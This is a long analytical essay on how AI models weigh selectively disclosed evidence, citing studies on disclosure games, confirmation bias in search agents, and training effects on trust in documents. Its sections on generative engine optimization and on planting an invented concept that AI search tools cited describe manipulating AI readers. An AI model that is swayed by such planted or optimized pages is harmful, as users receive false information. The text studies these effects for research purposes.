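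A model seldom knows the company's policy, but it can average over the possibilities. Suppose it thinks the company is equally likely to pick three of the ten trials at random or to show three favourable ones whenever it can. After seeing three favourable trials, the model should be 56% confident that the painkiller is good. It should also be 81% confident that the company selected its results, because three random trials would all be favourable only 34% of the time even for a good painkiller.

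The published results may give no sign of selection. *When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) proves that some kinds of publication bias produce exactly the same pattern of results as honest reporting would if the true effects were different. The model then needs information from elsewhere, such as a public register that lists trials before they begin.

Collecting more evidence of the same kind makes the error worse. A useless painkiller would come out ahead in about 50 trials out of 100, and a reader who found only those 50 and took them at face value would put the odds that it works at about 20 million to 1. *When More Evidence Hurts* (2026) proves a similar result for automated reviews of medical research. If the literature favours positive results, each additional study pushes a method that ignores this bias towards the verdict "beneficial". A language model that answered without documents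 had competitive accuracy, which the paper attributes partly to the model having absorbed the same bias in training. A model's stored knowledge is selected evidence too, so the model can't use it as a neutral check on the company's page.

### When silence is a bad sign

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that a seller gains nothing by hiding the truth from sensible buyers. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, gives the example of a salesman whose chart shows that one furnace costs less over its lifetime. A buyer might wonder which other charts the salesman chose not to show.

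Suppose products range in quality from 0 to 100, with every value equally common, and each seller can prove its product's quality at no cost. Buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would expect a quality of 50, so every seller above 50 would do better to prove it. The remaining silent sellers would then average 25, so those above 25 would prove their quality too. This continues until only the worst seller has no reason to do so. Economists call this unravelling. A buyer who reasons this way and knows that the painkiller company ran ten trials will count the seven missing ones as failures, which gives 7%.

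The argument assumes that sellers have the evidence, that buyers know this, and that proof is free and impossible to fake. Buyers must also know which way the seller wants to push them, and sellers must expect buyers to be suspicious. If half the sellers have no evidence, for example, the process stops early. Sellers whose evidence shows a quality below about 41 stay silent, because buyers can't distinguish them from sellers who have no evidence. So if an anonymous health site doesn't mention liver damage, that is only weak evidence that the author is hiding something, since the author may know nothing about it. The same omission by a manufacturer that has run the trials is stronger evidence.

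A seller who discloses a lot may still be hiding something. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) points out that a firm has so many figures it could publish that investors can never be sure it has published all the relevant ones. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds that, across a broad class of disclosure games, the possible outcomes range from full disclosure to none.

People are less suspicious of missing information than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were correct. Many receivers were too trusting unless they got repeated feedback. A model that recommends a painkiller usually gets no such feedback,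 because it isn't told whether the pills worked.

### Cheap talk and well-chosen tests

Unravelling requires evidence that the buyer can check. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied the opposite case, which economists call cheap talk, where a sender can say anything without penalty and the receiver can't check it.

A biased source's statement can still be informative if its interests are close enough to the reader's. Suppose an adviser knows a product's quality on a scale from 0 to 100 and wants the buyer to think it is 10 points higher. Exact figures won't work, because the adviser would add 10, the buyer would learn to subtract 10, and the adviser would then add more. But the adviser can credibly say "low" for products below 30 and "high" for the rest. The buyer takes "low" to mean about 15 and "high" to mean about 65. With a product of exactly 30, the adviser wants the buyer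 to believe 40, which is halfway between the two, so the two words are equally good. If the adviser wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, no message would be informative. The same is true of a company that always wants its painkiller to look as good as possible, so its bare assertion that the pills work should count for almost nothing.

In Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's theory of Bayesian persuasion (2011), the sender has less freedom, because they choose a test in advance and must publish the result, whatever it is. In their example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. An incriminated defendant is then exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants, and half of those convicted are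 innocent.

The judge knows how the investigation works and makes no mistake in her reasoning. Yet her verdict is right 70% of the time, the same as if she acquitted everybody. A painkiller company could similarly design a trial that many useless drugs would pass. A model that took this design into account would have the right credence that the drug works, but it would have learned little of use and would need a different source.

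In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) had language models play the court, using evidence from trials at London's Old Bailey. The large models' beliefs followed Bayes' rule moderately well, though the order of the evidence affected them somewhat. But the court always saw all the evidence by the last round, so the experiment didn't test whether models allow for evidence that a prosecutor leaves out.

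### Warning readers about the other side

A writer who can't stop readers from finding contrary evidence may warn them about it first. The philosopher Endre Begby calls this evidential preemption. *Against Evidential Preemption* (Butzer 2024) quotes its basic form as "my opponents will tell you that q; but I say p". For example, a website might write, "Other sites will tell you that 4 g of paracetamol is safe, but the real limit is 3 g." Evidential preemption differs from Zagzebski's preemption, in which an authority's word replaces the reader's own reasons.

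Begby argues that such a warning can make it rational to disregard the other sites later. A reader who has reason to trust a writer's claim normally also has reason to trust the writer's assessment of the evidence for and against it. Begby also argues, on Bayesian grounds, that evidence the reader already expects should change her mind less when it arrives, because it is less surprising.

Butzer replies that the warning is evidence that other people disagree, so the reader should lose confidence as soon as she reads it. Suppose a model gives a claim even odds, then reads a report supporting it with a likelihood ratio of 9, which makes the model 90% confident. The report adds that an equally good, independent site says the opposite. If the model is sure of this, its confidence should drop to 50% at once. Reading the other site will then change nothing, as Begby says, but only because the model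 has already counted that site's evidence.

Begby's argument is strongest when a hearer has good reason to trust Smith but knows nothing about Jones. She then seems to learn from Smith's warning that Jones will disagree that Jones is unreliable. Butzer replies that Jones's disagreement should still make her trust Smith slightly less. Smith would undercut Jones's denial by giving evidence about Jones, for instance that Jones would deny the claim whether or not it was true. Merely predicting the denial doesn't undercut it.

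Butzer also considers a law professor who warns that others will disagree with her about a Supreme Court ruling. A listener may then ignore the regulars at the local bar, but her expertise would have outweighed theirs even without the warning, and the warning doesn't entitle the listener to ignore another professor. Thomas Kelly, another critic of Begby, imagines two experts who each warn against the other, with a coin toss deciding which one the listener meets first. Begby agrees that the listener's belief shouldn't depend on the coin. For the same reason, a model shouldn't favour a page that warns against another just because it read the warning first.

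### How a query selects its own evidence

A reader can also select evidence without meaning to. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, asked people what they believed about topics such as caffeine and nuclear energy, then had them write a search term. The terms tended slightly to favour their existing beliefs, with correlations of 0.13 to 0.24. When people chose a food whose health effects they were unsure about, the correlation was 0.34, although only 8% said they were trying to confirm a belief.

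The researchers then randomly assigned people opposite search terms, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". After searching Google, the two groups held different beliefs on all six topics. In a follow-up on caffeine, people saw identical results but thought they came from different search terms. Their beliefs didn't differ, so the results rather than the wording had caused the effect. Broader search results made people more willing to change their minds, but prompting them to correct for narrow searches had limited success.

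A model that searches for "paracetamol 3 g limit" will mostly get pages that mention 3 g. If the search would return ten such pages whether the limit was 3 g or 4 g, finding them is not evidence for either limit. A search for "maximum daily dose of paracetamol" can return pages with either figure.

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested whether a user's wrong guess has this effect on models. They wrote collections of short documents about fictional people and events, then asked models to search them for an answer. In one version, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the model to check it. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between this version and the same question without a guess.

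| Model | Loss of accuracy | Drop in how often the search returned contrary evidence | Drop in how often the model opened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss. The two GPT models mostly failed to find the contrary evidence, Qwen3-Next often found it but didn't open it, and the last three models in the table usually opened it and still gave more wrong answers. The search tool matched keywords, so a query containing the guessed name returned pages about that person. The collections also held balanced sets of documents for the right and wrong answers, so it may have been reasonable to give the user's guess a little weight.

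Telling models to search for evidence against their leading answer raised accuracy by 23 points for Qwen3-Next and 30 for GLM-5. MiniMax opened more contrary evidence after this instruction, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) also studies confirmation bias in how models select evidence while exploring a problem. Tests that give models ready-made arguments to judge can't detect this bias.

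### Ranking, and pages written for AI readers

The order of the results matters too. In another of Xiao and Yu's experiments, the first page of results always held the same three documents, including one that supported a wrong answer and one that supported the right answer. Putting the document with the wrong answer first made nine of the ten models more likely to adopt that answer, by 8 to 66 points. When the models received all the evidence in full, the order had no detectable effect on nine of them. That comparison isn't exact, because the searching models could make only three searches or page openings in total. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) likewise finds that a position effect inflates ChatGPT's preference for its top-ranked sources.

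*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) finds that traditional search engines rely more on popular and reputable pages than AI search does, and recommends that AI search use more of them. Popularity is some evidence of quality, since people tend to link to pages they found useful, but they also link to jokes and to pages that tell them what they already believe. The paper also finds that AI search is less likely to cite sites that block Google's AI crawler. If accurate sites are more likely than inaccurate ones to block it, for instance if careful newspapers block it and sponsored health sites allow it, the remaining pages will be less reliable than the web as a whole.

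Earlier audits summarised in *What Drives AI Citations?* found that AI search strongly favours third-party coverage over companies' own pages. That offers some protection against a seller who shows only three trials. But companies can adapt, and *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* suggests that small companies should invest in positive reviews on sites that AI search often cites.

Publishers also rewrite their own pages to appear more often in AI answers, a practice called generative engine optimization. *Humanity's Last Choice* (2026) lists the techniques proposed in the original research, including authoritative phrasing, added citations and more fluent prose. If accurate and inaccurate publishers all adopt them, a confident tone and a list of citations will no longer help a model tell the two apart.

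It is unclear how well this works outside the laboratory. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that studies seldom show that an ordinary search will retrieve the edited page. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week*, reports on researchers who posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools cite. Four tools cited it within a week, but the researchers had little success with most of the other topics they tried. An invented concept, like the question of how many rocks to eat, has no competing pages, whereas a false limit for paracetamol would have to compete with thousands of pages that give the real one.

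### Whether models discount interested advice

*Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu et al., 2025) tested whether models take a speaker's motives into account. In a counting game, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed their answers more after secretly seeing another player's answer than after receiving that player's advice. This is sensible, because a player who might give misleading advice has no reason to falsify an answer she thinks is private.

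In the next experiment, a speaker recommended a product, such as an investment or a medical treatment. Wu and colleagues varied how close the speaker was to the listener and how much the speaker was paid for the recommendation, from nothing to $1,000. They compared each model's opinion of the product with what a rational listener would conclude from the model's own ratings of the speaker's trustworthiness and incentives. The correlation was between 0.79 and 0.91 for four large models without extended reasoning. It was lower for three reasoning models, at 0.72 for o3-mini, 0.71 for o1 and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1.

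The researchers then used transcripts of 300 real sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. The correlations fell below 0.2 for all three models tested, and several were close to zero. Asking the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlations, but only to 0.31 at most. Models did better on short transcripts than on long ones, which suggests that other details distracted them.

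The drop in correlation may exaggerate the models' failure. Every segment was an advertisement, so the speakers' motives probably varied less than in the earlier experiment, and less variation tends to lower a correlation. A model that distrusted all 300 segments equally would have had a correlation close to zero. The models tested are also old by now.

These tests concern biased speakers, and a model could distrust a speaker without working out what the speaker left out. A tester could use the painkiller page to measure directly whether a model works this out. One version would state that the company shows three favourable results whenever it can, and another that it shows all its favourable results. A model that reasons well should be 51% confident in the first case and 7% in the second. A third version would give no policy, to see whether the model asks how many trials there were.

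### What constant suspicion costs

Too much suspicion can mislead a reader as much as too much trust. If the painkiller company ran only three trials and reported them all, a reader who assumes it hid seven failures will be 7% confident when she should be 73% confident.

Models sometimes discard good evidence because of who supplied it. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) studies reports from people whom the prompt describes by race or another protected attribute. The models often treated such a report as worthless, and how often they did so depended on the description, not on the evidence. If a model starts out 50% confident that a chip is red, a report might justify raising that to 80%. A model that ignores the report stays at 50%. A model may do this to avoid judging people by race, but it ends up disregarding what they know.

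Every writer also leaves out most of what could be said, usually because it is irrelevant. A regulator's page for patients omits most of the trial data behind a dose limit, which probably helps patients. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) shows that senders and receivers can both benefit when senders choose what to disclose. Selection is a problem mainly when the omitted material would have supported the opposite conclusion.

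Buyers' suspicion can also change how much sellers disclose. In the unravelling argument, suspicious buyers force sellers to reveal more. But *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (Onuchic, 2022) describes a seller who uses information to steer buyers towards the most profitable products. If buyers can see which products those are, steering no longer works, so the seller may disclose less and leave the buyers worse off.

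Forewarning also relies on suspicion, since readers whom a website has taught to distrust everyone else are less likely to accept a correction. A model can guard against selection more easily by using neutral search terms, opening the regulator's page even if it ranks fifth, and checking how many trials a company registered before counting the ones it describes.

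## Whether training explains models' readiness to believe documents

Language models in several of these experiments followed claims that they had good reason to doubt, such as impossible statistics and hints from a source that was never right. They may do this because developers trained them to. Reading-comprehension exercises, a common kind of training data, pair a passage with a question, and the answer marked correct is in the passage. A model scores well by copying that answer and gains nothing by doubting the passage.

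### How an exercise rewards copying

Suppose a training passage gives the paracetamol limit as 3 g a day, and the marked answer to a question about the limit is "3 g". Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce its loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the marked answer. A model that used the odds formula might be 68% confident in 3 g, as with the earlier leaflet whose source scattered its errors. If it gave "3 g" that probability, its loss would be 0.39. A model that copied the figure with 99% confidence would have a loss of 0.01. Training therefore pushes the first model towards copying, whatever the true limit is.

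The loss rewards calibration about which answer somebody marked as correct, rather than about the drug itself. If the marked answer always comes from the passage, the best-calibrated probability for the passage's figure is 100%. This doesn't necessarily make the model credulous, because it might learn to copy only when a task looks like an exercise, just as a pupil can learn to give the textbook's answer in a test without believing it.

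Not every training exercise requires the model to copy from the passage, either. If the passage gives 4 g and the model has already stored that figure, recalling it reduces the loss as much as reading it does.

### From SQuAD to altered answers

SQuAD, a large reading-comprehension dataset from 2016, fits the hypothesis well. Each passage contains the answer word for word, as Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) note in *Context-Parametric Inversion*. SQuAD 2.0 added questions that the passage doesn't answer, but noticing that a passage lacks an answer doesn't require doubting what the passage says.

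In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) tested how models trained on reading comprehension answer when a passage is wrong. They took a passage stating that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917, replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan", and asked whom the US fought in the First World War. They used only questions that a model had answered correctly with the original passage. Their main models, trained on real Google queries, rarely gave the substituted answer to more than half the questions, so the training hadn't made them believe everything they read.

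But the quality of the training passages made a difference. The passages came from a search tool, and some didn't contain the answer. The less often they contained it, the more the trained model ignored passages and answered from memory. Training on passages that people had marked as containing the answer reduced this reliance on memory. This is the best direct evidence for the hypothesis, since it links how much a model relies on passages to how often its training passages contained the answer.

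Longpre and colleagues then added altered passages to the training data, with "Taiwan" marked as the correct answer. They wanted models that keep up with changing facts, but this training explicitly rewarded the model for repeating a falsehood. When a model answered a question from the training set with either the original or the substitute answer, it gave the original 2.6% of the time, down from 29.5%. Accuracy on unaltered passages improved by 4 to 7 points on unfamiliar questions.

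In *DisentQA*, Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2023) trained models to give two answers, one from the passage and one from memory. When a passage stated that Brazil borders Belarus and Romania, the model was supposed to answer "Brazil" from the passage and "Ukraine" from memory. Their fully trained model gave two different answers on about 82% of altered passages, so a model can learn to report a claim without adopting it. The training gave the model no practice in deciding which answer was true.

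Some later work still treats a model's answer as correct when it follows an altered passage. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) describes a system that uses a model's internal states to detect when a passage contradicts the model's stored knowledge, then increases the model's attention to the contradicting claim. The same detector could just as easily prompt the model to check the claim.

### Reliance on context rises, then falls

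Instruction tuning turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant by training it further on requests paired with good responses. Many of the requests include a passage, so the hypothesis predicts that models will rely on passages more as tuning continues.

Goyal and colleagues found that tuning at first made models more likely to follow a document over their own knowledge, but that most of this effect later disappeared. They tuned Llama 2 7B and repeatedly tested it on contexts that contradicted its stored knowledge. It followed the context about 30% of the time before tuning, 60% early on, and only about 35% later. Meanwhile, its scores on ordinary benchmarks, including SQuAD, kept improving. The same rise and fall occurred with two other models and two other tuning datasets.

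The researchers ruled out some simple explanations. Reliance on context still fell when they removed training examples about the facts in the test, and when they kept only examples that came with a context. It even fell when they trained the model on SQuAD itself, which is hard to reconcile with the simple version of the hypothesis.

Goyal and colleagues think a model comes to rely less on context during training because it can answer many of the training questions either from the passage or from memory. It has to read the passage to learn that somebody called Emmy played the violin, but it may already know that Einstein did. Early in training, the model does badly on questions like the one about Emmy, so they dominate the adjustments to its weights and teach it to use the passage. Once it can answer them, most of the remaining improvement comes from questions like the one about Einstein,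 where memory also helps. When the researchers removed the quarter of SQuAD examples that the model found easiest without the passage, its reliance on context no longer fell.

So accurate passages teach a model to trust its memory as well as the passage, because the two agree on familiar subjects. Altered passages like the one about Taiwan reward only copying. Training on a dataset full of falsehoods would therefore make a model more credulous than training on an accurate one, which is perverse if the aim is a model that believes what is true.

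Related evidence is mixed. Lee, Yoon and colleagues found in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* that models tuned on examples with a context relied more on the context and less on stored knowledge. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) found in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning* that tuning made most of the models they tested worse at finding a sentence hidden in a long text. The loss appeared when the prompt included the markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. Llama 2 13B recalled 92.1% of the key words with the markers and 95.8% without them, so tuning had not removed the ability. This test measures whether a model finds a statement, not whether it believes it, but a model that overlooks a statement can appear to doubt it.

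### Terse falsehoods and coherent passages

In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues compared three base models with their tuned versions. Each model had to complete statements, such as one about which sport Lionel Messi plays. The model first read either a single sentence saying that he plays basketball or a short passage adding that he had been drafted into the NBA. The table shows how often the models followed the falsehood.

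| Model | Single sentence: base / tuned | Coherent passage: base / tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% / 26.3% | 98.3% / 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.5% / 22.0% | 100% / 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% / 36.9% | 99.7% / 99.2% |

Tuning made the models much less likely to accept bare falsehoods, but hardly changed their response to coherent ones. The base models already followed the coherent passages almost every time, so instruction tuning can't have caused this. Pandere and colleagues also examined the models' attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Largely the same heads determined whether the models relied on context or memory before and after tuning, so tuning seems to have adjusted an existing mechanism instead of building a new one.

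The passages differed from the single sentences in more than coherence. They repeated the falsehood several times and ended with a question and the start of an answer, like a reading-comprehension exercise. The tuned models may have followed the passages because the passages were persuasive, or because the layout prompted copying. A tester could separate these explanations by presenting the single sentence in the question format and the passage without it. The models also had only 3 to 4 billion parameters, and the prompts omitted the markers that tuned models normally see.

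Larger assistants don't reliably reject short false statements. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one false sentence before a question, such as who directed a certain film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When the prompt told five models to use their own knowledge, they followed the sentence between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. Much of the apparent credulity may therefore come from a guess about the task, since someone who supplies a sentence and then asks about it usually wants an answer based on it.

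Tuning can have the opposite effect from the one in the table. *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared two older models before and after instruction tuning. Pythia-6.9B followed a conflicting context 5% of the time before tuning and 78% after, and OLMo-7B went from 39% to 72%. The result may depend on the tuning data, the prompts and when the tuning stopped. Pythia was one of the models in which Goyal and colleagues saw reliance on context rise and then fall during tuning, and a before-and-after comparison would miss that peak.

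### Repetition and errors in pretraining

If base models already trust passages, the cause must lie in pretraining, the initial training on general text. Kim and colleagues tested this by training small models from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university and field of study.

When training documents gave each person's details only once, the model memorised them but never learned to use a context. Other documents described each of three people twice, in different words and in mixed order. The model could then predict the second description by looking back at the first, and it learned both to use the context and to memorise the details. When the context contradicted what it had memorised, it consistently followed the context, even on facts it knew very well. So a model can learn to consistently believe documents over its own knowledge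 without ever seeing a reading-comprehension question, as long as its training documents repeat information without contradicting themselves.

The researchers then replaced 1% of the details in the first descriptions with random alternatives. The model still followed the context early in training, but relied on its memory instead once it had learned the facts well. The researchers suggest that this happens because copying from the first description is right only 99% of the time, so memory becomes more reliable once its accuracy exceeds 99%.

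The odds formula gives the same threshold. Suppose the model gives its stored city a probability of *m* and spreads the rest evenly over the other cities. A document names one of those others, and documents are right 99% of the time, with errors spread evenly too. The number of cities cancels out, and the odds in favour of the document's city are 0.99(1 − *m*) to 0.01*m*. The odds are equal when *m* is 0.99. When *m* is 0.90, the document is 92% likely to be right, and when *m* is 0.999, it is 9% likely to be right.

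The errors also made the model worse at answering from the context about people it had never encountered. As it relied more on memory, its accuracy on them fell to 31.5%. Making some people much more common than others in the training text, as they are on the web, raised this to 84.0%, because the model still needed the context for the rare ones. This model followed its memory for common people and the context for rare ones. With uneven frequencies but no errors, the model followed the context however confident it was.

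These models were very small and the texts were artificial, but saved versions of Pythia from different stages of its training show a similar pattern. The model relies on the context first, and its reliance on memory grows later. An earlier study of image classification, *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), also found that properties of the training data affect how much a model learns from its context and how much it learns in its weights.

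The original hypothesis is therefore too narrow. Reading-comprehension exercises can strengthen a model's trust in documents, but ordinary text alone can produce it, and later training can raise or lower it.

### Does trust lose its justification if training produced it?

Both kinds of training reward a model for predicting text, whether or not the text is true. This invites a debunking argument, which tries to undermine a belief by showing that whatever produced it had no connection with the truth. With the altered passages, for example, training rewarded "Taiwan" exactly as it rewarded "Germany". The argument provides an undercutting defeater, because if a model would have learned to believe passages just as readily had they been false, its inclination to believe a leaflet that gives a limit of 3 g is no evidence that the limit is correct.

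The natural reply is that a habit can be reliable even if nobody rewarded it for being reliable. A pupil who gets marks for repeating a textbook that somebody chose for its accuracy will end up with mostly true beliefs. People who build reading-comprehension datasets likewise tend to take passages from fairly accurate sources such as Wikipedia. On this view, which resembles Burge's appeal to normal conditions, a model is entitled to believe documents wherever they are about as reliable as those it was trained on.

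That condition matters most when a document contradicts the model. Suppose a model's memory is right 90% of the time and the training passages are right 98% of the time, with independent errors. When the two disagree and one is right, it is the passage 84% of the time, so following the passage is a good policy. If the model then reads web pages that are right 80% of the time, the page is right in only 31% of such disagreements. A model that keeps following the document will now be wrong more than twice as often as it is right in these cases, and the habit itself doesn't help it detect the change.

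Training on altered passages weakens the reply further. In the mixed training set that Longpre and colleagues built, about one in five passages contained a planted falsehood, yet the answer marked correct was always the one the passage supported. If a model trained on this set took its answers for the truth, it would trust passages too much, even in a world exactly like its training data.

Pretraining gives the reply more support. In the experiments with invented people, a 1% error rate was enough to change how far the model trusted the context, so the trust it learned did depend on the texts. But the model was responding to inconsistency. If every document had repeated the same false birth city, copying it would have worked perfectly, and nothing in training would have made the model more cautious.

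If the debunking argument relies only on the fact that training rewards prediction, it undercuts the model's memory as well as the leaflet, because the model also learned its figure of 4 g by predicting text. The argument then gives no reason to prefer either. Some of the models that Sokol and colleagues questioned gave up basic facts after accepting an argument like this. Having been trained to believe something isn't by itself a reason to doubt it. The debunker also has to show that the training would have produced the belief even if it were false, and that nothing else supports it.

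The debunking argument is therefore strongest against a habit of following any document in any setting, and the reply is strongest where somebody has checked the documents. A developer whose model reads only a vetted library of current drug labels has good grounds for letting it trust them. If the same model searches the open web, the success of trust in training is little evidence that trust will work there, and somebody needs to measure how often the kinds of pages it finds are right.

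## How well language models weigh documents against stored knowledge

To weigh a document against its stored knowledge, a language model has to estimate how reliable each one is and then combine the two estimates. A mistake at any of these steps can lead to the same wrong answer. Suppose a model's stored answers to yes-or-no questions about drugs are right 90% of the time, and it reads a page from a site that is right 70% of the time. If the two disagree and their errors are independent, the odds formula gives the stored answer a 79% chance of being right, so the model should keep it. A model that put its own reliability at only 60% would calculate 39% and switch. A model that overrated the site at 95% would calculate 32% and also switch. A model with accurate estimates of both could still switch if it didn't use them and just repeated what it had read.

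### How often wrong documents override right answers

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six leading models of the time on 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and recent news. Each question came with a document that contained the answer, and the researchers changed that answer by varying amounts. One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which is 30 mg. Without a document, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. It accepted documents that gave 30 or 45 mg, but kept 20 mg when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg.

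The table covers cases in which only the model's unaided answer or only the document was right.

| Model | Followed a wrong document over its own right answer | Followed a right document over its own wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% | 58.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% | 48.0 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% | 37.0 points |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% | 29.5 points |
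| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 79.3% | 26.4 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% | 21.5 points |

A model that followed right and wrong documents equally often would have a difference of zero between the two rates. Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted right documents about equally often, but GPT-4o gave up right answers for wrong ones almost twice as often as Claude Opus did. A model can therefore be as open to correction as GPT-4o without being as credulous.

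These figures probably overstate how credulous the models were. The researchers told them to "use the following pieces of retrieved context to answer the question", and GPT-4 followed the documents less when invited to use its own judgement. The models also had no way of knowing that the researchers had altered most of the documents. All the models were less likely to accept larger changes, which is sensible, because someone who believes the limit is 20 mg should find 300 mg less probable than 30 mg.

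Newer models can be just as easy to mislead. In Jeripity Venkata's tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always followed a single false sentence. When they first gave their own answer and were then shown the sentence as coming from a new source that disagreed, they still followed it 84.0% and 85.1% of the time, respectively. A sentence with no named author should seldom change an answer the model has good reason to believe.

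In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families multiple-choice questions on common sense and arithmetic, along with a right or wrong claim from a user, a document or both. The document had more influence than the user in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set. Further training after pretraining strengthened this preference. The difference in influence between users and documents almost disappeared when the claims fitted the question's subject more naturally.

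On average, the models accepted a right claim in place of their own wrong answer 78 to 90% of the time, depending on the questions and the source. They kept a right answer against a wrong claim only 31 to 41% of the time. After fine-tuning on a mixture of right, wrong and conflicting claims, Qwen3-8B kept 67% of its right answers, up from 18%, but accepted 65% of right corrections, down from 92%. The model became more selective as well as more resistant to claims, since the gap between how often it accepted a right correction and how often it abandoned a right answer grew from 10 points to 32.

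### Whether models know how reliable their own answers are

The simplest claims in that study contained no clue to whether they were true, so a model could respond well only by recognising when its own answer was likely to be wrong. There is some evidence that models do this. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, models followed a document less often when they had assigned a high probability to the answer they gave without one. But a 10-point rise in that probability made a model only 1 to 4.5 percentage points less likely to follow the document, depending on the subject.

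A weak effect may be reasonable if the probabilities are unreliable. GPT-4o's unaided answers had an average probability of 67.5%, but only 46.7% of them were right. Llama 3's averaged 73.2%, and 22.8% were right. These are averages per token, so they can overstate a model's confidence in a whole answer. A model this overconfident should often accept a document's answer even when it gives its own answer a high probability.

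GPT-4o's probabilities still contained information, unused in its answers, about whether it or the document was right. Wu and colleagues ranked the probability of a model's answer without the document among those of its other answers without one, did the same for its answer with the document, and kept the answer that ranked higher. They needed ranks rather than raw probabilities because answers given with a document nearly always had high probabilities. In cases where the model or the document was right, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but GPT-4o also ignored correct documents more often (8.5%, up from 2.1%).

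Jeripity Venkata found a similar pattern in newer models, using visits to a subject's Wikipedia page as a rough guide to how much a model had learned about it. After committing to an answer, Llama 4 Maverick abandoned it on 84.6% of obscure subjects and 53.8% of popular ones. All five models abandoned their answers more often on obscure subjects. By contrast, Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models made the best use of outside information on the sets of questions they already answered most accurately, where they needed it least.

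In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) tested whether a model's stated confidence changes as Bayes' rule requires. Supporting evidence should raise confidence, contrary evidence should lower it, and irrelevant evidence should leave it unchanged. The table shows the results for science questions.

| Passage supplied | GPT-3.5: stated confidence / accuracy | GPT-4o: stated confidence / accuracy |
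|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% / 67.0% | 92.5% / 73.0% |
| Accurate explanation | 94.3% / 84.1% | 98.6% / 91.5% |
| Passage about another question | 71.4% / 53.0% | 86.1% / 70.0% |
| False explanation | 82.7% / 57.2% | 87.5% / 67.5% |
| Right answer reached by guessing or vague memory | 83.5% / 85.4% | 90.2% / 88.0% |

The models passed the first test but failed the third, because a passage about something else made them less confident. The strangest result is in the last row, where the models often adopted an answer that the passage had supported only with a guess, yet their stated confidence fell slightly. Their answers and their stated confidence seem to have depended on different features of the text.

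The results for false explanations are harder to interpret. On arithmetic problems, these explanations raised GPT-3.5's confidence from 74.0% to 93.1% while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%. But the confidence figures measure the model's confidence in whatever answer it gave, and a model that changes its answer can reasonably be more confident in the new one. A cleaner test would track the probability the model assigns to one fixed claim. Even then, as *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) points out, the test can't show whether supporting evidence has influenced a model that starts at 100%.

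*To Trust or Not to Trust?* (2024) introduced situated faithfulness, in which a model's trust in a document depends on how confident the model is in its own answer. In one version the model reports its confidence, and in another a rule supplies it. This approach can help a confident model resist a false document, but the right decision also depends on how often such documents are wrong.

### Combining the estimates

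A model may combine evidence in roughly the right way but use the wrong numbers. Guo and colleagues gave small models hints attributed to professors, friends and dogs. A hint multiplied the odds of the answer it named by about the same factor whether the model had initially given that answer a probability of 10% or 90%, and the other options kept their relative probabilities. Bayes' rule requires both results if the source has a fixed reliability and its errors are spread evenly across the wrong answers.

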